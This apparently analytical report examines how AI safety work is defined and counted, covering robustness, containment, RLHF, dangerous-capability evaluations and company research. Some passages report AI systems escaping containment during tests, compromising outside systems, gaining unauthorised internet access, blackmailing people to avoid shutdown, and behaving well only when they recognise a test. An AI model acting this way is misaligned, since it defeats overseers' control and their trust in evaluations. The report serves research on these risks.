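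Finally, useful work often has other motives. Leech's example was Stanford's Center for AI Safety, which worked on many of the topics he considered relevant without mentioning AGI or alignment. Company employees outside safety teams can also do such work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares. A content-based count would also have to look for relevant work among the remaining staff.

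### Attempts to write the rule down

Riedel and Deibel (2020), in *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, considered both intent and content when deciding which papers to include. TAI means transformative AI, usually understood as AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A paper had to be directly motivated by the challenge of making such AI go well and contribute substantively to meeting that challenge. It also had to be written for researchers, but it didn't need to be peer reviewed.

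A paper could qualify without mentioning transformative AI, because some researchers avoid the subject for the sake of appearances. Riedel and Deibel admitted that judging motives was inherently subjective, but they did it because far too many papers were merely relevant to safety. These included every paper on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. They also wanted to support researchers motivated by the problem and help them find one another. In the invented country, their rule would include roughly the 60 people who both intend to help and do.

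Riedel and Deibel's database suggests that a rule based on intent needn't be limited to known organizations. For 2020 it held 82 technical papers in traditional formats, of which 50 came from 17 organizations with a safety focus. The other 32 came from elsewhere and passed the same test of motive, though Riedel and Deibel had not searched comprehensively for such papers.

Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, rated whole research areas by content. He scored ten areas by how much they help prevent AI from posing risks comparable to human extinction, and separately by how neglected they were. He called the scores, which are all out of 10, entirely subjective. Those for 2030 are forecasts.

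| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimization | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
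| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Computational social choice studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Agent foundations is theoretical work on what it means for something to make decisions. Out-of-distribution robustness is the ability to cope with conditions unlike those in training.

Fairness scores 6 on this list about existential risk and preference learning scores 1, even though preference learning, which tries to work out what a person wants, sounds much closer to alignment. Critch scores fairness higher because he thinks society will have to make demands of AI companies, and a company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible if nobody has shown how to meet it. Research on fairness can therefore help make AI governance credible, even if the researcher cares only about present-day discrimination.

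An estimator who counted areas scoring at least 6 would include five of the ten, two of which most people would call AI ethics. But the scores can't be used as the shares in the earlier formula, because a score of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of the work in an area is safety work.

Others who classify by topic reach different results. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) puts fairness in a side section for topics that are relevant to safety but less associated with it. This placement partly reflects how people use the word "safety", so even a list of topics can depend on usage as well as content.

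In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked researchers to make the case for their own papers using a form they designed, the X-Risk Sheet, to analyze how a piece of safety research bears on existential risk. They thought it was a mistake to require a direct link between a paper and a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems have many indirect causes. For example, a cheaper safety feature may prevent an accident because more developers include it, and better monitoring tools can help operators who have stopped noticing alarms.

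This is good safety engineering but hard to use as a rule for counting, because if indirect effects are enough, a capable researcher can connect almost any paper to safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika limit this by also asking whether the work improves the balance between safety and general capabilities, so work that mostly makes AI more powerful has a weaker claim to being safety work. The sheets still rely on researchers' own accounts of their work, and someone who has never thought about existential risk is unlikely to fill one in.

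### Whether the work would have happened anyway

Another test is whether people would have done the work anyway, usually because companies needed it. Riedel and Deibel made this an explicit rule and excluded any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concerns about transformative AI.

The test appeals to funders, who don't want to pay for work a company would have paid for anyway. Critch thought robustness to changing conditions was never likely to be neglected, because companies can't sell AI products that fail outside the laboratory. The radiology commenter's team, for example, had to build additional models to check that each scan showed the right body part in the right orientation.

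Even alignment research can be commercially necessary. Ben Garfinkel, whom Leech quoted in the discussion, gave the example of a cleaning robot that its makers reward only for removing dust. It might throw away dusty valuables or tear open a cushion to get at the dust inside. Nobody would buy such a robot, so its makers would have to find a better way to give it goals. An estimator who applied the test strictly might exclude that research, even if the researchers wanted to prevent a catastrophe.

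If companies in the invented country would have paid for the work of 10 of the 60 people who help intentionally and 120 of the 150 who help unintentionally, the test would cut the useful total from 210 to 80. In a real count, the 10 and the 120 would be guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

Timing makes the guesses harder, because a company might have developed a method eventually, but three years too late. The same kind of work can also pass the test at first and fail it later. Critch expected interpretability's neglect score to fall from 8 in 2015 to 2 in 2030. If companies start paying for interpretability because safety researchers showed it was useful, later work on it would fail the test, and the field would appear to shrink as a result of that success.

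The test is therefore better suited to deciding what to fund next than to measuring how much work exists. 80,000 Hours has usually kept these questions separate. It scored how neglected a problem was by direct effort alone, because indirect effort is hard to measure, and accounted for indirect effort when judging how much more progress extra resources would bring. If an estimator excludes commercially motivated work from a headcount but assumes that companies will solve part of the problem, that part has to include the work of the people excluded.

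## Robustness, security and reliability research

Robustness research studies how well a system keeps working under unfamiliar conditions or deliberate attack. Companies would pay for much of this research anyway. Early AI safety researchers treated it as one of the field's main subjects, but some newer counts leave much of it out.

### What the research covers

Adversarial examples are inputs designed to make a model fail. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), a CSET brief, traces research on them to two papers from 2014 and 2015. In the first, researchers imperceptibly altered photographs of a school bus and a white dog, and their image classifier confidently labeled both as ostriches.

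Distribution shift happens when people use a model in conditions that differ from those in its training data, and it can happen without an attacker. For example, a model that learned to read X-rays from one hospital's machines may make more mistakes on X-rays from another hospital's.

Uncertainty estimation research develops ways to estimate how likely a model is to be wrong. If a model gives only a 55% probability that a mole is harmless, a clinic can send the patient to a doctor, but the clinic gets no such warning if the model gives 99% and is wrong.

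*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed distribution shift as one of five research problems in 2016. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, an agenda that Dan Hendrycks and three colleagues first released in 2021, had four main areas, including robustness and monitoring, and put uncertainty estimates under monitoring. They reasoned that models would take on high-stakes work, where a rare event or a determined attacker could do great damage. Image classifiers were also convenient to study, and a method that made them more dependable might later work on more capable systems.

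### Robustness in the CSET brief

Toner and Acharya use "AI safety" for technical research that aims to identify and avoid unintended AI behavior. They looked at three kinds: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a model learns what its goal should be instead of people specifying it. They used CSET's map of science, which groups papers into clusters based on the citations between them.

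The researchers took keywords, such as "adversarial example" and "safe exploration", from three overviews of the field. They then listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. After reading 20 to 30 titles from each cluster, they kept 13. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which fewer than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. That left eight clusters with 15,197 papers. This method can find papers that use none of the keywords but cite the same work as papers that do.

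The last column of the table multiplies the size of each cluster by the share of its papers that Toner and Acharya estimated to be relevant.

| Area | Clusters | Papers | Share of papers | Relevant papers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 40% | 5,640 |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 33% | 4,200 |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 27% | 2,900 |

Robustness makes up 40% of all papers and about 44% of the relevant ones. Its share of relevant papers would be 46% if we used the lower estimates for two of the reward-learning clusters in an appendix to the brief.

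These are shares of the three areas that Toner and Acharya searched, so adding a fourth area would lower them. "Robustness" here mostly means adversarial examples, and one cluster of 4,406 papers, 29% of the total, was almost entirely about them. Part of the reason may be that Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" off their keyword list, because researchers use the term in so many areas of machine learning.

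### Image classifiers and language models

Silva and Oduro count research on adversarial robustness as safety if it concerns large language models or agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and as reliability if it concerns narrow vision models, which do a single job such as recognizing road signs.

The rule applies only to deliberate attacks. Uncertainty estimation and research on the truthfulness of models already in use go into the reliability class. A paper on stopping people from using prompts to get dangerous advice from a chatbot would therefore count as safety, but a paper on getting the same chatbot to express uncertainty about a date probably would not.

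The rule also ignores a researcher's methods and motives. If a university group tests a defense on image classifiers in 2020 and adapts it to chatbots in 2025, only the chatbot paper counts. Some of the growth in safety papers probably comes from researchers who applied the same question to a different kind of model.

The rule can be hard to apply. One of the researchers reviewed 30 papers that two language models had disagreed about keeping, and found that the study had wrongly kept 18, including some on the security of narrow models.

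This boundary is one reason Silva and Oduro put 31.0% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers under reliability. It also affects how much robustness research stays in the safety class. Silva and Oduro count 127 papers on adversarial robustness, while the 2026 conference tracker, described in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, has 298. The table adds red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses).

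| | Conference tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences | 3 | 10 |
| Years | 2019–2026 | 2020–2025 |
| Safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (12.8%) | 127 (5.8%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12.3%) | 422 (19.3%) |
| Both topics | 584 (25.1%) | 549 (25.2%) |

The studies cover different conferences and years, so the gap between 298 and 127 does not measure the effect of any single rule. Robustness and red-teaming together make up almost exactly a quarter of safety papers in both studies, so much of the gap may come from how each study divides papers between the two topics, which does not affect the size of the field.

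The early years suggest that the studies also differ in which papers they count. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. In Silva and Oduro's data for 2020, more than half of the safety papers were about interpreting and understanding models, while robustness, defenses, capability control and threat modeling together made up 18%. The tracker may include some early work on image classifiers that Silva and Oduro's rule excludes. But both samples are small, with 26 safety papers for 2020 in the tracker and 34 in Silva and Oduro's data. Early papers also can't explain the whole gap, because the tracker has only 114 safety papers in total from before 2023.

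### Whether robustness should count

A safeguard against misuse does little good if people can easily get around it. Britain's AI Security Institute has a team that stress-tests such safeguards and helps developers improve them. In a study, the institute and the research group EleutherAI found that filtering harmful material out of a model's training data can be ten times as effective as later defenses at resisting attempts to retrain the model for harm. Even a narrow count of AI safety work should include that study if the filtered material concerns biological weapons.

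Companies also rely on monitors, which are often AI models, to detect dangerous behavior. OpenAI tests whether its monitors can detect a new model's unsafe actions before employees use the model outside the research environment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. A monitor that detects only the kinds of misconduct in its training data could miss a new kind, which is a case of distribution shift. A monitor's uncertainty estimates also need to be accurate enough for doubtful cases to be passed to a person. These needs are a good reason to count as safety work some of the research that Silva and Oduro put under reliability.

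The case against counting this research as safety work starts with the quality of the older papers. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that tiny changes to an image's pixels are a poor model of real attacks, because real attackers seldom need to keep their changes invisible. Gilmer's co-author Ian Goodfellow had also co-written the 2015 paper that helped make the topic popular. Toner and Acharya also worried that the prestige of adversarial examples may have led researchers to neglect neighboring problems. If these critics are right, the count of 4,406 papers in the largest cluster overstates how much work went into making AI safer.

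Their criticism applies less to language models, because people do use prompts to try to get past chatbots' safeguards. This is a point in favor of Silva and Oduro's dividing line.

Including all reliability research would also count ordinary product quality work as AI safety work. A bank that stopped its fraud detector from failing during the holidays would count as contributing to the field, and so would almost any company that sells AI. Scores on some robustness tests rise as models become more capable in general, so a better score doesn't necessarily reflect safety work.

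An estimator would ideally sort this research by what could happen if the system failed. Sorting by the kind of model is only a rough substitute, since a vision model that guides a weapon can do far more damage than a chatbot that recommends films. But it is at least practical, because abstracts usually identify the kind of model studied and often leave out the consequences of failure.

### Protecting and containing models

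AI companies also employ security staff, who may publish little and so hardly appear in paper counts. Some of them protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and try to remove its safeguards. If the model is dangerous enough, protecting its weights helps prevent a catastrophe. But the company would guard the weights anyway, because they are among its most valuable property. A definition limited to unintended behavior would usually exclude this work, because a thief acts deliberately.

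Containment means keeping a model from reaching the internet or other systems during training and testing, since the model itself may be the intruder. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's defenses against a repeat include familiar security measures, such as isolated computing environments and network barriers, and tests in which teams of its own models try to escape.

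Containment should count under all four definitions in the earlier table. It reduces harm, uses the methods of safety engineering and deals with behavior the developer did not intend. It can also help humans keep control of a very capable system, which is a central concern of the narrow definition.

Conventional cybersecurity, which protects things like email, payroll and customer records, is much harder to justify as AI safety. The best argument for including it is that small security lapses can let a model get past its containment. In September 2026, a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. OpenAI's policy paper calls for stronger safety and cybersecurity standards together, and lists problems to fix, including insecure software and weak access controls.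 But nearly everyone in an IT department helps to prevent configuration errors, and counting them all would make the total meaningless.

### What OpenAI files under safety

OpenAI now files some of its containment work under safety. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November 2026 with the label "Safety", starts with containing models during research. It then covers alignment tests and monitoring while employees use a model, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release. In September, OpenAI had used the same label for *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs.

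However, the labels aren't consistent. In October, OpenAI filed *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which is entirely about containment, under "Security". The table has more examples from OpenAI's *Safety* and *Security* news pages.

| Subject of the post | Date in 2026 | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face incident | August 26 | Security |
| Safety cases for training | September 28 | Safety |
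| Disrupting attempts to copy its models' abilities | September 30 | Security |
| Containing models in training | October 23 | Security |
| Detecting misalignment in its most capable models | October 29 | Security |
| A system for tracking and stopping AI workloads | November 9 | Safety |
| Managing risk from training to release | November 18 | Safety |

The post on detecting misalignment is the most surprising, because detecting misalignment is AI safety work under almost any definition. An estimator who relied on the labels would leave it out. An August post from OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, is labelled "Company" and groups securing research environments, monitoring models' reasoning and alignment research under one heading about safeguards.

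OpenAI uses its labels to sort announcements, and they may not match its teams, so they are weak evidence of who counts as safety staff. But if the company now counted its containment engineers as safety staff, a new total could be higher than Olson's March figure for that reason alone.

Spending figures are even more sensitive to what counts as safety work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. If that overhead applied to $1 billion of computing, counting the monitoring as safety would add $200 million to the field's budget without changing its headcount.

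The invented company from the earlier table shows how counting security staff changes a headcount. Suppose 10 of the 59 people in its last group work full-time on security. Two contain models in training, three protect weights and five do conventional cybersecurity. The company's narrow total rises from 8 FTEs to 10 if the estimator adds only the containment staff, to 13 if the people who protect weights are also added, and to 18 with the whole security team.

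## Human-feedback training and dangerous-capability evaluation

AI companies do two other kinds of work partly for safety and partly for other reasons. They train models on people's ratings, which makes the models less harmful and easier to sell. They also test models for dangerous capabilities, which helps them choose safeguards, satisfies regulators, and can show developers how to get better performance from a model.

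### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. Such a model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

The developers first have the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and ask people which is best. Most people find comparing answers easier than writing an ideal one.

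Next, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score r, and a standard formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read.

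Finally, the developers adjust the language model by trial and error so that its answers score higher. They usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and original models give to the answer, and β sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model tends to produce strange answers that score well but that no rater would like.

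The results depend on the raters, who may reward flattery or miss mistakes in answers they don't fully understand. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) describe this as a growing difficulty, since people will find it harder to judge the output of more capable models. In one variant, an AI model does much of the judging, using principles written by people.

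### From alignment research to product

RLHF came out of alignment research. Paul Christiano, one of its main developers, first wrote about the idea in 2015. In 2017 he and five colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that it worked for video games and simulated robots, one of which learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

Christiano's team at OpenAI then applied the method to language models. By the time he left in early 2021, some of his colleagues were adapting it for OpenAI's products. Their best-known result was InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. Raters preferred answers from a small InstructGPT model to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

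Delaney and colleagues concluded in 2024 that techniques like RLHF benefited companies most by making models much more helpful. An estimator who counts 2017 work on RLHF as alignment research therefore has to decide whether the method still counts when every company needs it to sell a chatbot.

### The dispute over its effects

In 2023 Christiano defended his early work on RLHF. He thought it was hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before anyone had tried the simple solutions. The components of RLHF are also necessary for more ambitious methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides who is right.

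Some people in AI safety objected that RLHF had sped up commercial AI. One critic estimated that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as $10 billion of investment would, and gave RLHF most of the credit. Christiano replied that training the model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well, that ChatGPT succeeded largely because it was easy for the public to use, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway.

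Their positions were closer than they first seemed. The critic was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was probably willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought very advanced AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks, while the critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks. Neither had much evidence. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in early 2023 and had apparently not been trained with RLHF, but poor training data could also explain its behavior.

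The other main objection is that RLHF hides deeper faults, since it trains a model to avoid whatever looks bad to raters, and some bad behavior looks fine to them. Christiano answered that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. He also thought RLHF made it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers.

Two essays by Anthropic researchers show where this argument stood more recently. In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Jan Leike was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic tests its models by having one AI system try to provoke misbehavior and another judge the transcript, and its models from late 2025 did much better than those from May 2025. Leike also reported that fairly simple additions to the training data had almost eliminated "agentic misalignment", which includes blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

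Models may behave well only because they recognize a test, which would support the objection about hidden faults. Leike's team found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 especially likely to notice tests. After they removed the dataset, the model noticed fewer tests and also misbehaved less. This is useful evidence against the objection, but it comes from one company's model.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger agreed that most models of the time were pretty well aligned, but he thought developers had so far met only the easy versions of the problem. People could still check what the models did, and misaligned models often put their bad reasoning in writing. He expected later models to hide such reasoning better, especially if companies trained them to pursue goals in the real world over long periods.

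Leike also thinks aligning systems much smarter than people is an unsolved problem, so the two mainly disagree about how encouraging the recent progress is. Boaz Barak of OpenAI took a similar position in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), arguing that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

Christiano conceded that improving RLHF wasn't automatically alignment research, and he wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure. This may be the most useful part of his defense for a count. By that standard, the count would include a project on training models to answer correctly where people can't check the answers, but not one that only makes a chatbot's tone more pleasant.

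### Human-feedback work in a count

Paper counts aren't based on a rule that strict. The 2026 conference tracker puts 457 of its 2,328 safety papers (20%) under alignment training, and Silva and Oduro put 398 of their 2,182 (18%) there. Excluding all of these as product work would cut the totals to 1,871 and 1,784. But many of them are not about RLHF itself, and some deal with the failures Christiano had in mind.

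Whether a paper counts as safety work can depend as much on its angle as on its subject. In Silva and Oduro's data, a 2025 paper on how alignment training harms racialized users counts as ethics. A paper that improves the same training would usually count as safety.

The effect on a headcount could be even larger. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 FTEs "in some sense" work on alignment by repeatedly adjusting a model's outputs, mostly in companies' post-training teams, which turn a model that continues text into a finished assistant. Adding 500 FTEs to McAleese's total of 1,100 would raise it by 45%, though his figures for safety teams may already include some of these people.

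Counting safety workers by team name can treat people who do similar work differently. According to Arb Research, Google DeepMind has a safety team whose work includes training models to refuse harmful requests. Meta describes safety as "integrated into" its capabilities research, so an engineer doing similar work there might not be on a safety team.

A post-training engineer might spend one day a week making the model refuse to help with biological weapons, another reducing flattery and false statements, and the other three on tone, formatting and coding. The table shows how much of this engineer's time an estimator would count as safety work under different rules.

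| Inclusion rule | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the work | 0.2 FTE | 0.4 FTE |
| Intent, if the engineer only wants a better product | 0 | 0 |
| Intent, if the engineer wants to prevent a catastrophe | 0.2 FTE or more | 0.2 FTE or more |
| Only work the company wouldn't have done anyway | Close to 0 | Close to 0 |
| Membership of a safety team | 0 | 0 |

With 500 such engineers, the content-based rule adds 100 FTEs to a narrow count and 200 to a broad one. "Or more" applies to an engineer who sees the whole job as practice for controlling more capable systems. The fourth row is close to 0 because companies have strong commercial reasons to do all of this work. Delaney and colleagues note that RLHF also protects a company's reputation and helps it comply with rules on what a chatbot may produce.

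The fairest way to count post-training staff seems to be by the share of their time spent on safety-related content, which would include a day of work on responses about weapons but not a day of work on formatting. But an outsider would have to guess that share.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do serious harm if someone misused it or it escaped control. It differs from an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. For example, a model could be very good at breaking into computers but never do so unless asked.

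Evaluators start with a threat, such as a cyberattack on a power company, and break it down into tasks they can test safely. In the next step, called elicitation, they try to get the best performance from the model, for example by giving it software tools, letting it make many attempts or training it further on similar tasks. Finally, they compare the result with a threshold, or with what people can do with and without the model.

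Elicitation can decide the outcome of an evaluation. Suppose a company has promised stronger safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 of 50 hacking tasks, and its model completes 10 by itself but 25 with good tools. A hurried evaluator who skipped the tools would report that the model was below the threshold, though a more careful one would have found it above.

The right test also depends on how people will use the model. A model with internet access can do more harm than one without it, so it needs stricter testing. Evaluators can test a model during training, before release and again after release, when new tools may have made it more dangerous.

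Companies run many of these tests themselves. The research nonprofit METR is known for testing how well models can act without human help, and government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute test models from the leading companies. Outside testing can affect a company's reputation. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it had a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of external testers.

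The results of dangerous-capability evaluations matter most in companies' frontier safety policies. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sixteen companies agreed in May 2024 to publish such policies and four more joined later, but only twelve had published one by December 2025. All the policies METR first studied had capability thresholds.

### Whether measuring a danger is safety work

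One argument for counting dangerous-capability evaluations as safety work is that companies need them to apply their own safety thresholds. A company that has promised to add safeguards once a model can help make a weapon has to find out whether the model can do so. The European Union also requires evaluations of the most capable general-purpose models.

But a test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the result. It may also be too easy. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies have an incentive to design evaluations that look rigorous but that their models will pass. Paying outside evaluators only partly solves this, because companies may prefer those with easier tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore want governments and philanthropists to fund independent evaluations, however much companies spend on their own.

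Evaluations may also help developers make models more capable. Evaluators who build better tools to elicit a model's hacking skills may learn how to make AI agents more useful in general. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR's tests of whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, which could help anyone building more independent agents. Researchers also make faster progress when they have a clear score to improve.

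These are plausible mechanisms, but Delaney and colleagues don't measure how much evaluations have contributed to capabilities. Companies have plenty of commercial reasons to improve their agents, so the contribution may be small.

Reviews of the field divide this work differently. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of Arb Research's review, lists capability evaluations as a separate research agenda. The 2025 edition's stated scope excludes evaluations of general capabilities. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* puts the detection of dangerous capabilities under red-teaming.

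General and dangerous capabilities are hard to separate. A test of whether a model can do AI research measures ordinary progress, but several frontier safety frameworks also treat that ability as a danger. One workable rule would be to count an evaluation as safety work if someone has decided in advance how to respond to a bad result. A coding test would then count if its result could trigger safeguards, but not if a company used it only for marketing.

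A strict estimator who excludes work that would have happened anyway gets an odd result for evaluations required by law. A company would presumably run these whatever its staff believed, so the estimator would exclude the people running them, even those who work only on preventing catastrophes.

### Why evaluations yield so few papers

Dangerous-capability evaluations account for 55 (2.4%) of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers and only 11 (0.5%) of Silva and Oduro's 2,182. Silva and Oduro conclude that the catastrophic risks behind the public case for AI safety are almost absent from its peer-reviewed research. But their count may underestimate the work on these risks, because their data leave out workshops, benchmark tracks and industry reports.

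Companies publish many evaluation results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Arb Research says OpenAI's 60-page system cards contain a large amount of its published safety work. One card can report months of testing by many people, but a count of conference papers includes none of it. Companies keep other results private because publishing them might help an attacker or a competitor.

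Classification probably removes some papers too. Both counts list each paper under one main topic, so an evaluation in which researchers try to get weapons advice out of a chatbot could easily be counted under red-teaming instead, a much larger category in both. Silva and Oduro also have a category for evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, with 91 papers.

The small number of conference papers is therefore poor evidence that few people do this work. It is better evidence that academic researchers, who publish mainly at conferences, do little of it.

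### Counting the companies' own research

Delaney and colleagues tried to get closer to the companies' work by counting their papers directly. They wrote their study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. A paper had to meet three conditions:

- **Company:** Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI had published it on its website, or the first author listed one of them as an affiliation.
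- **Date:** it came out between January 2022 and July 2024.
- **Subject:** it was relevant to developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents.

The last condition resembles the narrow definition, but it is about methods of building safe systems. Delaney and colleagues left out policy research, ways of reducing risks from models already in use, and technical measures against model theft. They read each paper's title and abstract, and the rest of the paper if they were unsure.

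They found 80 papers, of which 31 were on human feedback, 19 on interpretability, 10 on robustness, 9 on safety evaluations and 11 on smaller topics. An earlier version of the study missed some relevant papers because of faulty code, and IAPS still gives the old total of 61 in one summary. Correcting the code raised the total by almost a third without any change in the definition.

| Count | Safety papers | Human feedback or alignment training | Evaluations |
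|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | 80 | 31 (39%) | 9 (11%) |
| Conference tracker | 2,328 | 457 (20%) | 55 (2.4%) |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 398 (18%) | 11 (0.5%) |

Both topics make up a much larger share of the companies' research than of conference papers, but the categories differ. Delaney and colleagues count alignment evaluations under evaluations, and their human-feedback category includes methods such as debate that help people oversee more capable systems. The conference counts put most of that work under scalable oversight. Adding scalable oversight would raise the human-feedback shares to 27% in the tracker and 23% in Silva and Oduro's data, still well below the companies' 39%.

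Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, reused some of this data with a much broader rule. They counted any technical or policy research that identifies or reduces harms from AI, or makes models safer or more reliable, before or after release. They also added Meta, Microsoft and six American universities, and extended the period to cover January 2020 to March 2025. Of 9,439 papers on generative AI, 1,178 qualified, including 383 from the five companies.

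The rise from 80 to 383 company papers reflects the wider definition, the longer period and the two extra companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. Strauss and colleagues also calculated fractional totals, in which a company with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half of it. Counting this way reduced their sample by around two fifths.

Strauss and colleagues noticed that even the larger count seemed to omit the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations. Their data had only an earlier version with no citations. One missing paper hardly changes a total of 1,178, but it matters a great deal when they rank companies by citations.

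Lennart Finke used a simpler method in *How much of AI labs research is safety*. He collected 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, and had a language model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share of Anthropic's work appeared to fall over time, but a reader pointed out that Finke had missed many safety posts that Anthropic published only on a separate alignment blog.

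Another reader raised the more basic objection that the companies publish little of their research on making language models more capable, so nobody outside can calculate what share of their research goes to safety. If a company did 100 safety projects and 900 capabilities projects but published 50 of each, its safety share would look like 50% when it was really 10%.

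## Fairness, AI ethics and responsible-AI programs

Adding research on AI ethics can nearly triple a count of AI safety papers. Most of this research counts under the broad definition, but almost none does under the narrow one. Privacy, legal and compliance staff do much of the responsible-AI work in companies, alongside their other duties.

### What the work consists of

Silva and Oduro sorted their 4,226 ethics papers by subject. The table adds an invented example for each group.

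| Group | Papers | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness and discrimination | 1,778 | 42.1% | Making a lending model equally accurate for different groups |
| Privacy and surveillance | 976 | 23.1% | Training a model without exposing patients' records |
| Information, society and values | 723 | 17.1% | Studying how AI spreads misinformation |
| Accountability and transparency | 194 | 4.6% | Giving people a way to contest an automated decision |
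| Participation and power | 194 | 4.6% | Designing a benefits system with the people who depend on it |
| Governance and law | 183 | 4.3% | Comparing standards for AI in public services |
| Auditing | 178 | 4.2% | Checking whether a hiring program rejects too many women |

Bias audits are probably the best-known part of the field, but only 67 of these papers are mainly about carrying out audits. Paper counts miss much of this work, because an auditor who reports to a client on its software may never publish anything.

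The mix of topics also depends on which conferences an estimator examines. Almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, while those at FAccT and AIES also cover governance, participation and accountability.

### How the two communities grew apart

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worried about machines much more intelligent than people. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned such worries into a technical agenda, and effective altruism heavily influenced the field. AI ethics draws on applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of technology. According to Silva and Oduro, it grew out of research on systems already in use, such as a health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. FAccT and similar conferences established this research in universities, while AI safety developed mainly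 outside them.

The two communities also tend to explain failures differently. If a hiring program turns down too many women, a safety researcher might conclude that its developers gave it the wrong goal. An ethics researcher would be more likely to ask about the past hiring decisions it learned from, who chose to use it, and whether rejected applicants can appeal.

Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that discourage cooperation. Critics of AI safety say speculation about catastrophe takes talent, money and attention away from people AI is already harming. Critics of AI ethics say calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

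### How often they work together

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship links joined two authors from the same community. They used this share to measure homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. It was 73.5% for links involving a safety author and 68.2% for links involving an ethics author. They left out anyone with only one paper, which reduced the network to 4,564 authors.

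These three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation had only two groups. For every 100 links between the communities, they imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) ≈ 83.1%

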